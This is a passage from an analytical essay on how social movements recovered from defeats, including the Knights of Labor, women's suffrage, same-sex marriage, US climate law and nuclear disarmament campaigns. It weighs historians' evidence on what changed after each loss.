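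Other movements shrink without a clear break, as members turn from public campaigning to changes in their own lives. Faupel's *The Transformation of the U.S. Feminist Movement, 1910-2005* found that American feminism became more individual and less political in the 1920s and again in the 1980s, when its surroundings had grown more hostile. The 1920s retreat followed a major victory, the Nineteenth Amendment, so defeat cannot be the only cause of such retreats.

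### The collapse of the Knights of Labor

The Knights of Labor was the largest American union of the 1880s and organised unskilled as well as skilled workers. Its membership grew enormously after it won a railway strike against the financier Jay Gould. The union began to collapse in the second half of 1886, after a bomb killed police officers at a labour rally in Haymarket Square, Chicago, and the authorities cracked down on the labour movement.

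Voss traced 203 of the Knights' local branches in New Jersey to find out which survived. *The Collapse of the Knights of Labor* (2007), an essay on her later book, reports that before 1887 branches were less likely to fail in places with an employers' association. This is probably because employers organised where the Knights were already strong. From 1887 to 1895, branches that faced an employers' association were more likely to fail. The coefficient was 0.52 and statistically significant. If it is on the logarithmic scale usual in models of failure rates, the failure rate was about 68% higher where employers had organised.

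Newark's leather industry is an example of how this happened. In 1887, a strike and lockout involved 1,255 of the industry's 1,800 workers. The manufacturers, who had recently formed an association, recruited replacements from Europe. The city's federation of unions declined through 1888 and early 1889.

Historians have also blamed the Knights themselves. The Canadian Museum of History says that arguments over whether to rely on elections, strikes or arbitration paralysed the union. An older theory is that skilled workers left because unskilled ones were joining, but Voss found no link between the failure of craft branches and the arrival of less-skilled branches. Her figures make employers' opposition a strong explanation in New Jersey, but they do not fully separate it from internal conflict, because defeats by employers may have caused many of the quarrels.

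Voss also tested whether winning local elections helped the Knights. The coefficient for an electoral victory was 0.70, in the direction of faster failure, but it was not statistically significant. The 2007 essay concludes that elections made no difference, but an estimate this large and uncertain is better evidence that there was too little data to tell.

Her work also shows that it can be hard to tell when an organisation died. Some branches had a recorded end because the national office revoked their charter or declared them lapsed. For others the date is unknown, so Voss used the last mention she could find. A branch that dropped out of the newspapers in 1888 but kept meeting until 1890 would be recorded as dying in 1888. Groups that collapsed before anyone wrote about them are missing from the data, so historians who rely on surviving records will tend to overestimate how often movements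 recover.

A badly beaten movement can still benefit from surviving. Voss points out that British unions of less-skilled workers also grew quickly around 1890 and then lost much of what they had gained. Many survived, and they expanded again when labour unrest returned in the twentieth century. American workers were restless in the same period, but by then the Knights were too small to benefit. Voss attributes the difference largely to British employers, who were less powerful than American ones and less determined to destroy unions.

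### Coming back after the miners' strike

The British miners' strike of 1984–85 was a defeat on a similar scale. Miners stayed out for about a year to prevent pit closures, then went back to work without an agreement. Karen Beckwith's *All is not lost* (2016) follows the communities around Parkside Colliery in Lancashire, especially the women, through the strike and a later campaign against closure. She asks whether and how activists mobilise again after a loss.

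Beckwith gives reasons to expect either result. A loss can strengthen opponents, remove the issue from politics and weaken the ties between members, and a government may also imprison the movement's leaders. But people may also return because they fear losing everything. How they explain the loss to themselves seems to matter too, according to other work by Beckwith that Wiklund reports in *Smart management of defeat*.

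In 1992 the government announced a new round of pit closures that included Parkside. Women set up a protest camp at the pit, and the following Easter four of them occupied it underground for several days. One of the four was Anne Scargill, who had been a leading activist during the strike. Experience from the first campaign may have helped the second start quickly, but the pit still closed.

Activists in Lebanon have shown similar persistence. For *Failure in the air*, Musallam spent more than a year with independent activists in Beirut, whose campaigns had repeatedly collapsed in ways that could look final to outsiders. Many stayed involved between waves of protest, and telling each other stories about past campaigns helped them keep seeing themselves as activists.

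Both studies follow only people who came back, just as Tulis and Mellow's book covers only losers who later won. The studies can therefore describe how activists recover from defeat, but not how often they do.

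## What did suffrage, marriage and climate campaigners change after losing?

American campaigners for women's suffrage, same-sex marriage and climate legislation each lost heavily, changed their approach and later won a national decision. These are again campaigns that won after losing, but the campaigners left plans, vote counts and arguments about what had gone wrong, so we can check what they changed and what else might explain the wins.

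### Women's suffrage: a change of arena

In autumn 1915, men in four eastern states voted in referendums on women's suffrage. Suffragists lost all four, with 42.5% of the combined vote.

| State | Yes | No | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 385,348 | 441,034 | 46.6% |
| New York | 553,348 | 748,332 | 42.5% |
| New Jersey | 133,282 | 184,390 | 42.0% |
| Massachusetts | 162,615 | 295,702 | 35.5% |

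The totals come from *Women's Suffrage*, a history that two of the movement's leaders, Catt and Shuler, wrote after they had won. New York was the largest prize. According to Baker's *Getting and keeping the vote*, more than 20,000 people marched up Fifth Avenue ten days before the vote there, but men in every borough of New York City voted no.

Carrie Chapman Catt, who had led the New York campaign, blamed the defeats on liquor money and weak election law. Brewers and saloon owners opposed suffrage because they expected women to vote for prohibition. In her September 1916 speech *The Crisis*, Catt said that 25 states had no procedure for contesting or recounting a referendum, so a crooked result would stand. She also thought that a separate suffrage ballot, like the one in Massachusetts, made it easy to show bribed men who could not read how to vote no. Pennsylvania printed the question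 on its main ballot and had the best result of the four states.

This is weak evidence of fraud. Pennsylvanians may have been friendlier to suffrage, and Catt admitted that nobody had proved the brewers paid for the opposition in the four states. She also spoke with contempt of the immigrant, Native American and illiterate men who could vote when she could not, which makes her a poor judge of their reasons.

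Other New York suffragists noticed that many men had not voted on the question. They divided the state into twelve districts and set out to canvass every household, as New York Heritage's *Winning the Vote in New York State* describes. Daily Suffragist's *Losing New York, 1915* offers a blunter explanation for the defeat, that most men in New York did not want women to vote. Suffragists needed a way around the ballot box if fraud was to blame and more doorstep conversations if men were unconvinced, and they eventually tried both.

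The constitutions of New Jersey and Pennsylvania kept a defeated suffrage amendment off the ballot for five years, and suffragists in Massachusetts thought another attempt would be futile. Suffragists could try again soon only in New York, but Harriot Stanton Blatch, one of the state's best-known organisers, gave up on state referendums and turned to the federal amendment.

An amendment to the US Constitution needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress and then ratification by three quarters of the states, which at the time meant 36 of 48 legislatures. Campaigners who took this route had to persuade a few thousand legislators instead of millions of male voters. Catt became president of the National American Woman Suffrage Association in 1915, and her lobbyists in Washington counted votes and found that the amendment would fail. She concluded that congressmen were ignoring suffrage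 because too few people in their own districts were pressing them on it.

At an emergency convention in Atlantic City in September 1916, Catt therefore proposed using state campaigns to put pressure on Congress. The association would pay for promising campaigns and avoid "detours" into hopeless ones, including much of the South, according to the Library of Congress's *Carrie Chapman Catt's "Winning Plan"*. Elsewhere, suffragists would ask legislatures to let women vote for president, which did not require a referendum. Each new group of women voters would give more members of Congress a reason to care about suffrage. Associations from more than 36 states signed a private compact to carry out the plan, according to another chapter of Catt and Shuler's history, reproduced in Infoplease's *Women's Suffrage*.

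Mead (2018) points out in *The Woman Suffrage Movement in the United States* that none of these ideas was new. The federal amendment had been before Congress since 1878, and Catt said she had preferred that route for 25 years. The defeats of 1915 probably made it easier to persuade others of a plan she already favoured. She also told delegates facing state referendums that even a loss would be useful, because it would leave them with an organisation ready to work for ratification.

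New York voted on women's suffrage again in November 1917. Suffragists had collected the signatures of 1,030,000 women who wanted to vote, and this time they won by 102,353 votes. They lost narrowly outside New York City and carried the city by 103,863. Catt and Shuler say that Tammany Hall, the city's Democratic machine, decided not to interfere, partly because some of its leaders' wives were suffrage organisers. But Baker reports that Tammany had also declared itself neutral in 1915, so official neutrality cannot fully explain why the result changed.

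During 1917, the number of presidential electors women could vote for rose from 91 to 232. In January 1918 the House of Representatives passed the suffrage amendment with exactly the two-thirds majority it needed. The amendment then failed in the Senate by two votes and, a few months later, by one. Suffragists campaigned against hostile politicians in the 1918 elections, and a new Congress passed the amendment in June 1919. Tennessee became the 36th state to ratify it in August 1920.

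Even then, Catt's plan was only one possible explanation for the suffragists' success. Alice Paul, who had worked with the British suffragettes, broke with the national association and founded what became the National Woman's Party. She urged women in the western states to vote against the Democrats, President Woodrow Wilson's party, until they supported the amendment. In January 1917 her members began picketing the White House. Police eventually arrested 218 women, and prison staff force-fed some who went on hunger strike.

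Each organisation later claimed to have converted Wilson. Behn (2004), in *Woodrow Wilson's conversion experience*, sides with Catt, arguing that the pickets looked disloyal in wartime and that most letters from Paul's own members described bad coverage in their local newspapers. The historian Eleanor Flexner, whose work Behn reviews, also doubted that the pickets helped, but credited Paul with making the federal amendment central to the movement again between 1913 and 1916. If Flexner is right, Paul had begun the shift towards a federal amendment before the defeats of 1915.

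In November 1917, New York's men voted for women's suffrage and officials released the suffrage pickets from jail. Wilson endorsed the federal amendment in January 1918, so the timing is consistent with either the state vote or the pickets having influenced him.

The First World War may also have won votes for suffrage. Arnsbarger (2023), in *The Political Economy of Women's Suffrage and World War I*, compared House votes on suffrage in 1915 and 1919. Congressmen were about 14 percentage points more likely to support the amendment where women's participation in paid work had risen by an extra 3.65 points between 1910 and 1920. Some of that rise may have come before the war, so she also used records of which industries hired women during the war. Her analysis of House votes cannot explain the result in the Senate, where the amendment came closest to failing.

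Teele (2020) argues in *Women & the Vote* that politicians in many countries supported women's suffrage when they faced competition and expected women to vote for their party. This fits Catt's belief that Congress would respond to women who already had the vote.

The effect of Catt's plan is also hard to separate from that of the First World War. Catt's association offered its members for war work, and Wilson cited women's service when he asked the Senate to pass the amendment. The amendment finally passed the Senate with only two votes more than it needed, so anything that moved a few senators could have been decisive. Catt's plan, the war and perhaps Paul's campaign may each have been necessary.

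### Same-sex marriage: a change of message and sequence

In November 2004, voters in 11 states banned same-sex marriage in their constitutions. The average vote was about 70% to 30% in favor of the bans, according to Bridgespan's *Audacious Philanthropy Marriage Equality*. By June 2005, 18 states had such bans and only Massachusetts allowed same-sex couples to marry.

The leaders of ten organisations met in New Jersey in May 2005. Some would have preferred not to make marriage a leading issue, as BuzzFeed News' *The 2005 Decision To Go Forward With The Fight For Marriage Equality* (2015) recounts. They agreed on a strategy paper, *Winning Marriage* (2005), which gave two reasons for the movement's trouble. Its opponents believed time was against them and were fighting as if this were their last chance, and the movement had studied how to defeat particular ballot measures but not how to change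 people's minds about marriage.

The leaders set an intermediate goal called 10/10/10/20. Within 15 to 20 years, they wanted ten states with marriage, ten with civil unions that gave nearly all the rights of marriage, ten with more limited protections, and more favorable public opinion in the other twenty. They expected a national decision about five years later. Until then, they planned to work in their strongest states first, lose as few court cases as possible and leave the federal government alone.

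Evan Wolfson, who founded the campaign group Freedom to Marry and helped to write the paper, thought that civil rights disputes in America usually end with a national decision by Congress or the Supreme Court. In his view, the campaign had to create conditions in which one of them would "finish the job", as Wolfson (2017) later put it, and partial gains were acceptable only as steps towards that. His colleague Marc Solomon wrote in a post for the University Press of New England (UPNE, 2015) that a "watered-down goal like civil unions" would not have inspired so many people to campaign.

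Marriage campaigners lost again in 2008. California's supreme court allowed same-sex couples to marry in May, but in November voters took the right away by passing Proposition 8 with 52% of the vote. Arizona and Florida passed bans on the same day. The target in the 2005 paper was to win at least one such ballot that year.

After Proposition 8, campaigners did more of the research the paper had called for. Much of their earlier advertising had been about rights, benefits and discrimination. Interviews and polls suggested that this was part of the problem, because many voters thought people like themselves married for love while gay couples wanted legal benefits. Erickson's *Why Marriage Matters* sums up the conclusion that campaigners should emphasise gay and lesbian couples' desire for the commitment and responsibility of marriage. New advertisements showed couples who had been together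 for decades, often with their parents or straight neighbours speaking for them.

In May 2012, North Carolina became the 30th state to put a ban on same-sex marriage in its constitution. That November, voters in Maine, Maryland and Washington approved same-sex marriage, and voters in Minnesota rejected a ban. The winning side got less than 54% of the vote in all four states.

Some campaigners departed from the planned sequence. In May 2009 the American Civil Liberties Union advised couples to marry where they could but not to sue, predicting in *Make Change, Not Lawsuits* (2009) that most lawsuits would "set us all back". That same month, when only three states allowed same-sex couples to marry, a new group led by the political consultant Chad Griffin filed a federal lawsuit against Proposition 8. The case reached the Supreme Court in 2013 and restored same-sex marriage in California, but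 did not produce a national ruling. In a separate case, which many of the established groups supported, the Court struck down the federal government's refusal to recognise same-sex marriages. Lower courts then overturned one state ban after another, and in June 2015 the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide by five votes to four.

The movement therefore won ten years after the meeting, rather than 15 to 25, without meeting several of its own conditions. The leaders had thought that if 30 or more states passed bans, they would have to repeal a significant number before turning to the federal government. Thirty states did, and voters had not repealed any of the bans by the time of the ruling. Courts in New York, Washington State and Maryland had also ruled against the movement soon after the paper appeared. Either the leaders were too cautious, or something outside the plan contributed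 much to the win.

The most obvious candidate is public opinion, which was already moving before 2005. In Gallup polls, support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 42% in 2004 and 60% in 2015. That is about 1.9 percentage points a year before the strategy and 1.6 afterwards, but the later figure becomes 2.3 if the calculation starts in 2005, when support dipped to 37%. The polls therefore cannot show whether the strategy changed the trend.

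Maine is a closer test of the new message because it voted twice. In 2009 its voters repealed a law allowing same-sex marriage that the legislature had passed, and in 2012 they approved one. Support rose by about five points between the two votes, but by about ten in Gallup's national polls, so the general shift in opinion could account for the whole change in Maine even if the new advertising had no effect. The 2012 vote also took place on the day of a presidential election, when more young people turn out, and six months after President Barack Obama endorsed same-sex marriage.

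The new message may still have worked. Campaigners had been trying to shift national opinion for years, so they may deserve some credit for the trend. In contests this close, an advertisement that persuaded two voters in a hundred could have changed the result. But campaigners didn't run the old advertisements in any state in 2012 for comparison, and the organisations that praised the new ones had also helped to develop them.

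### Climate law: a change of coalition and instrument

The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Under cap and trade, the government limits total emissions and companies must hold a permit for each ton they release. A company that can cut emissions cheaply can sell its spare permits to one that can't. The limit falls over time, so permits become scarcer and fossil fuels cost more to use. The bill aimed to cut US emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below that level by 2050.

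Eight Republicans voted for the bill and 44 Democrats voted against it. In the Senate, supporters needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Democratic leaders gave up in July 2010 without holding a vote. Their party lost the House that November.

The best-known diagnosis of the climate bill's defeat is *Naming the Problem*, by the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013). It compares the bill with the health care law that the same Congress passed in March 2010. Both reforms were attempted under the same president and in the same recession, so she concluded that neither a weak economy nor a lack of leadership from Obama was enough to explain the defeat. She looked instead at how the two campaigns were organised.

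According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight global warming* (2013), the United States Climate Action Partnership, an alliance of environmental groups and large companies, was the main force behind cap and trade. It concentrated on bargaining in Congress and expected its business members to bring in Republican votes, which it needed because Democrats from coal and oil states would vote no. Health reformers had also bargained with industry, but they had a separate coalition of unions and community groups that pressed legislators from outside.

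By 2009 cap and trade no longer had the Republican votes it needed. The party's presidential candidate had supported it the year before, and WGBH's *Will the Grass Be Greener in Obama's Second Term* (2013) notes that people still expected a bipartisan deal. Skocpol thought that conservative media and think tanks had turned Republican voters against climate policy from 2007 onwards. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) makes a weaker claim, that Fox News's attacks on climate science at least coincided with the shift.

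Theda Skocpol proposed a broad popular movement behind a simpler bill that would limit emissions and pay the proceeds to every citizen. The writer and activist Bill McKibben said she had performed "a real service", according to DeSmog. Others thought she was too hard on environmentalists. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* agreed that the radicalisation of the Republican Party was the root of the failure, but added that much of Washington had also missed it. Legal Planet's *The Future of Climate Politics Pt 1* (2013) lists replies including one whose title denies that the green groups were the problem.

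Health care reform had advantages that a carbon cap lacked, which limits what other movements can learn from the comparison. Democrats had wanted national health insurance for more than sixty years, and no state's economy depended on leaving people uninsured. Many senators from coal states would probably have opposed a cap however well its supporters had organised.

Campaigners took years to replace cap and trade. Obama turned to regulation, but in 2016 the Supreme Court suspended his main rule on power stations. Voters in Washington State, among the most environmentally minded in the country, rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018. By then unions, young activists and groups from polluted neighbourhoods were calling for public investment and jobs instead. Democrats increasingly proposed to make clean energy cheap rather than fossil fuels expensive.

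The result was the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, which was estimated at the time to provide about $370 billion for energy and climate. It offered tax credits for wind and solar farms, nuclear plants, electric cars and the factories that make the equipment. Apart from a fee on methane leaks from oil and gas operations, it put almost no price on emissions. That probably made it easier to pass, because it imposed few of the losses that Patashnik links to backlash.

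The record of Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, shows how much the change of policy instrument mattered. In a television advertisement for his 2010 Senate campaign, he fired a rifle at a copy of the cap-and-trade bill. Twelve years later he negotiated the final version of the Inflation Reduction Act and cast one of the votes it needed to pass.

The new law matched only half of Skocpol's advice. Its supporters had stopped relying on Republicans, none of whom voted for it. But although activists had helped to make climate change a priority for Democrats, Manchin and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, negotiated the final text in private, and it sent no cheques to citizens.

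Procedure and luck also helped. In 2022 Democrats used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority. Senators had voted in 2009 to keep climate legislation out of that procedure, and the cap-and-trade bill might have passed if it had needed only 50 votes. Democrats had 50 seats in 2022, including two won in close Georgia runoffs in January 2021, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke the tie. The price of solar power had also fallen by more than 80% since 2010, so a given subsidy bought far more clean energy.

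Supporters hoped that the subsidies would also protect the law. Much of the new investment went to districts with Republican representatives, and in August 2024 eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all the credits. Campaigners had wanted this policy feedback, but it was too weak to protect the law. In July 2025 Congress passed President Donald Trump's tax and spending law, again by reconciliation and with a vice president breaking a tie in the Senate. Only two House Republicans voted against it.

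That law ended the credits for buying electric cars in September 2025 and for home solar panels at the end of the year. Wind and solar farms qualified for credits only if construction began by July 4, 2026 or they were running by the end of 2027. Congress also postponed the methane fee until 2034, but credits for nuclear power, batteries and carbon capture largely survived. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for its limits on emissions from cars.

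The effect of the original defeat is also hard to measure. US emissions in 2020 were about 20% below their 2005 level, so the country met the bill's first target even though the bill failed, largely because of cheap natural gas and the pandemic. The more important loss was a legal limit on emissions that would have kept falling until 2050, which the subsidies did not include.

### What stayed fixed and what moved

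All three groups of campaigners kept their goal but changed how they pursued it. Suffragists asked legislators, rather than male voters, to decide. Marriage campaigners changed their message to voters and tried, with less success, to control the order of the fights. Climate campaigners shifted the cost from companies that emit to taxpayers, and stopped expecting business to deliver Republican votes.

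It was not always clear beforehand which demands were essential to the goal. Many economists and environmentalists had treated a price on carbon as the only serious climate policy, but others saw it as one means of cutting emissions and could accept subsidies instead. Marriage campaigners, by contrast, refused to settle for civil unions, even though these offered most of the legal rights of marriage. A movement may reject a useful substitute if it defines its goal too narrowly, or accept an inadequate one if it defines the goal too loosely.

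Suffragists faced a similar choice in 1914, when some of their lobbyists backed a weaker amendment that would have sent the question back to the states and let them discriminate against Black women. Most suffragists rejected it and kept their formal goal, but the movement's leaders did not defend that goal equally for all women. Many white suffragists had been willing to sacrifice Black women's votes to win over the South, and after 1920 southern officials kept most Black women from voting for decades.

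The new approaches also led to some wins that are much harder to reverse than others. Repealing the Nineteenth Amendment would take two thirds of Congress and three quarters of the states. Five justices could reverse the marriage ruling, although a 2022 statute would still require the federal government to recognise existing marriages. Opponents of the Inflation Reduction Act needed only a majority in each chamber and a president willing to sign, which they had within three years.

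## What did campaigners against nuclear weapons change after losing?

Campaigners have opposed nuclear weapons since 1945, longer than any other movement has opposed an existential risk. They failed to win international control of atomic energy in 1946, a freeze on the arms race in the 1980s and an agreement on disarmament at a treaty conference in 2005. After each defeat, some campaigners changed their demand or took their cause to a different forum. They won several treaties this way, but states have since abandoned some of the most important ones.

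### From international control to a test ban

After Hiroshima, many of the scientists who had built the bomb wanted an international body to control atomic energy. The public was less worried, and more than 80% of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japan, according to Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021). The US government still took up the idea, and in June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international agency would manage the plants that could make bomb fuel, and the United States would give up its weapons once the controls were working. Countries that cheated would be punished, and no great power could veto the punishment in the Security Council.

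The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban the weapons first and would not give up the veto. On December 30 the commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called the vote "a triumph for the American plan". But the plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. According to the Department of Energy's *International Control*, the plan had failed by early 1947.

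Some people blamed the plan's failure on Baruch's refusal to bargain. Time's *Atomic Age* complained that he seemed to treat the slightest change to it as an outrage. But a more flexible negotiator might not have saved the plan either. Joseph Stalin had started a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts.

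Goldschmidt, a former head of the French atomic energy commission, thought the last chance of returning to a world without nuclear weapons disappeared when the talks failed. He pointed out that the United States had only about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and two dozen by mid-1948, so it could not have hidden many of them from inspectors.

The movement then shrank. President Harry Truman's 1947 loyalty order made government scientists afraid of being called communists, Falzone (2012) writes, and the main group campaigning for a world government ran into money trouble and McCarthyism. Many Americans came to see the bomb as a way to deter the Soviet Union.

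In 1954 campaigners found a much smaller demand than international control, a ban on nuclear tests, which would let every nuclear power keep its bombs. That year an American bomb tested in the Pacific exploded with the force of about 1,000 Hiroshima bombs, and its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of the crew died. *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* reports that India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to testing. A ban also addressed a danger in people's own homes, because radioactive strontium from the tests was turning up in milk.

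In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling and some 2,000 other scientists signed a petition against nuclear testing, and activists founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). One of its advertisements showed Benjamin Spock, the country's most famous pediatrician, frowning at a small girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried." *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that by late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to testing that had begun the year before.

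The defeat of 1946 may explain little of this change. Nehru's appeal came eight years later, and SANE was a new organisation. Fallout would probably have alarmed people whatever had happened to Baruch's plan.

Negotiators spent years trying to ban all nuclear tests, and inspections were the main obstacle. Earthquakes can look like underground explosions on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that US Air Force analysts overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, which made the problem look worse than it was. The analysts' work was so secret that the mistake took years to find. By early 1963 President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six inspections a year, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered two or three.

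They never closed that gap, but leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the need for inspections on each other's territory, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, and the US Senate approved it 80 to 19. America's military chiefs had agreed to support it only if Kennedy met their conditions on further testing.

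### What the test ban achieved and what it cost

The three countries stopped testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. This was a gain for public health, since a US government study in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 American deaths from cancer. France and China refused to join. France carried out 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, and China carried out 23 by 1980.

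After the treaty, the arms race continued through underground testing. Boyer notes that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it. This comparison makes the treaty look somewhat worse than it was, because neither superpower tested for almost three of the earlier years. Even so, the weapons laboratories could keep developing new warheads. The physicist Bernard Feld later called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster."

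The movement faded quickly. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16% did. The Student Peace Union, which had once attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded.

The campaigners who remained later turned much of their attention to the Vietnam War. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, disarmament, tests and the spread of nuclear weapons shared item nine on an agenda otherwise about Vietnam. But the Student Peace Union had folded before the major American escalation in February 1965, so the war cannot explain how the decline began. Television had little to show once tests were out of sight, and Boyer also mentions the easing of tension after the Cuban missile crisis, enthusiasm for nuclear power and the spread of deterrence theory, which made the weapons seem less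 likely to be used.

The sociologist David Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that even modest official concessions tend to make it harder for antinuclear campaigners to mobilize people. This may have happened after the 1963 test ban treaty, although it is hard to separate the treaty's effect from that of the calmer US-Soviet relations that made it possible. The treaty was a victory for campaigners, but it did not produce lasting success for their larger cause.

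Campaigners might not have done better by holding out for a full ban. More pressure might have worked, since the two sides were only a few inspections apart, but Khrushchev had a reason to refuse any inspections. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". Countries did not sign a full ban until 1996, and it has never come into force.

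### The Nuclear Freeze

By the late 1970s many peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. Opponents could easily say this would leave the country at the mercy of the Soviets. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young arms researcher, told a meeting of activists that most Americans would support them if they asked both countries to stop. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" proposed that the two superpowers freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. She presented the freeze as a first step, to be followed by deep cuts.

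Forsberg and a colleague planned to win over peace groups first, then large national organisations and the general public, and to enter elections only in 1984. Some supporters in western Massachusetts did not wait, and put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980. Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that it won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. Maar adds in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that these included 30 of the 33 towns Ronald Reagan carried in that day's presidential election.

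Reagan's arms build-up, and his officials' talk of winning a nuclear war, then brought in far more supporters than the organizers could have recruited alone. On June 12, 1982, between 750,000 and a million people rallied in New York, the largest political demonstration in American history until then. That autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. About 60% of more than 18 million voters were in favor. The referendums had no legal force, because states and cities do not control nuclear weapons.

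Opponents thought a freeze would be dangerous. Reagan said it would leave the country "desperately vulnerable to nuclear blackmail". The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) conceded that the idea appealed to the public, but argued that Americans had consistently opposed agreements that would leave them weaker than the Soviet Union or rely on the Soviets to police themselves. The freeze's simplicity helped it win votes but left the military balance and verification for negotiators to settle.

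The White House organised against the campaign while borrowing some of its language. In internal memos that Maar quotes, one aide warned that officials could not "totally neutralize" the movement and should avoid deriding its supporters. Another thought they had to adopt the word "freeze" to win over any significant part of the movement. In March 1983 Reagan gave people who feared nuclear war something else to hope for when he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield that critics called "Star Wars".

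In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected an immediate freeze by two votes. It passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but only after weakening it with amendments, and later that month it voted to fund flight tests of the new MX missile. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and the campaign's electoral arm had 20,000 volunteers in 32 states, but Reagan won 49 states.

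The movement was already losing momentum. It had moved its headquarters from St Louis to Washington around the time it turned from local organising to legislation. Waging Nonviolence (2015) suggests that the move may have come too early, because hundreds of thousands of local supporters never learned what to do next. Maar puts more blame on politicians who used the idea to win votes and then weakened it.

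After 1984, activists focused on narrower aims, such as ending nuclear tests and stopping particular weapons. According to Scott's *National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE)* (2024), the Freeze merged with SANE in 1987, and the combined group became Peace Action in 1993. In 1992, Congress passed a law that paused testing, allowed a few more tests and then banned them unless another country tested. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since September 1992.

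### The dispute over the Freeze's influence

The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated the freeze the campaign asked for. But in 1987 they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched medium-range missiles, and in 1991 they agreed to cut their long-range weapons. Historians disagree about how much the campaign contributed to these agreements.

David Cortright, who led SANE for much of the 1980s, argues in an essay for the Kroc Institute that the freeze movement had a great deal to do with Reagan's shift toward arms control. His best evidence is that Reagan and his officials softened their language before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow in March 1985. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." The next year, according to his secretary of state, he said that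 "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Reagan was thinking about the politics of arms control, at least at that moment.

Cortright also credits campaigners with helping to cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50 and to stop a plan to move them around the deserts of Utah and Nevada. These claims are easier to check than claims about influence on a president's beliefs, but ranchers and the Mormon Church also opposed the desert plan.

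Wittner also gives the movement some credit for Gorbachev's policies. Gorbachev often met Western campaigners and said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups. But he had other reasons to want fewer weapons, including a failing economy, and praising Western peace activists was useful to a Soviet leader.

Meyer argues, more cautiously, that the movement pushed Reagan back towards arms control, which gave Gorbachev room to pursue reforms at home. He warns that officials rarely admit that protesters influenced them, so researchers have to look for policy changes that are hard to explain any other way. This method is sensible, but researchers who miss another cause can give a movement too much credit.

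Sceptics point out that both treaties came after the movement had declined. Peterson complains that Wittner credits the movement with helping to end the arms race but does not acknowledge that it failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term. Some recent biographers go further and portray Reagan as having always hated nuclear weapons and as someone who would have sought cuts without any protests. Reagan's admirers often add that the Soviets agreed to remove their medium-range missiles only after NATO had deployed its own, and that a freeze in 1982 would have prevented that deployment.

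The history of the 1987 treaty gives some support to each side. In November 1981, Reagan proposed that neither superpower should have medium-range missiles in Europe. Richard Burt, a US official, said the idea came from protesters' banners, according to History News Network. Many observers at the time thought Reagan had chosen it because the Soviets were bound to refuse. If both accounts are right, protesters influenced the offer, but it became a treaty only when a different Soviet leader accepted it. The protesters were also mainly European, since the Freeze was still little known outside parts of the United States.

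The evidence for the Freeze's influence is strongest for the change in Reagan's language and the renewed interest in talks between 1982 and 1984, and much weaker for the arms cuts themselves. Wittner claims that the campaign secured its objectives by the early 1990s, and by then the United States and the Soviet Union had largely stopped testing and building new nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union was collapsing, and that alone might have stopped the arms race.

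### A treaty without the nuclear powers

The third defeat came in May 2005, at a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under this 1968 treaty, most countries promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Members review the treaty every five years and decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2005 they spent more than half of the four-week conference arguing about the agenda. The United States did not want to reaffirm disarmament promises from earlier conferences, and Iran and Egypt had objections of their own. The conference ended without agreement on anything of substance.

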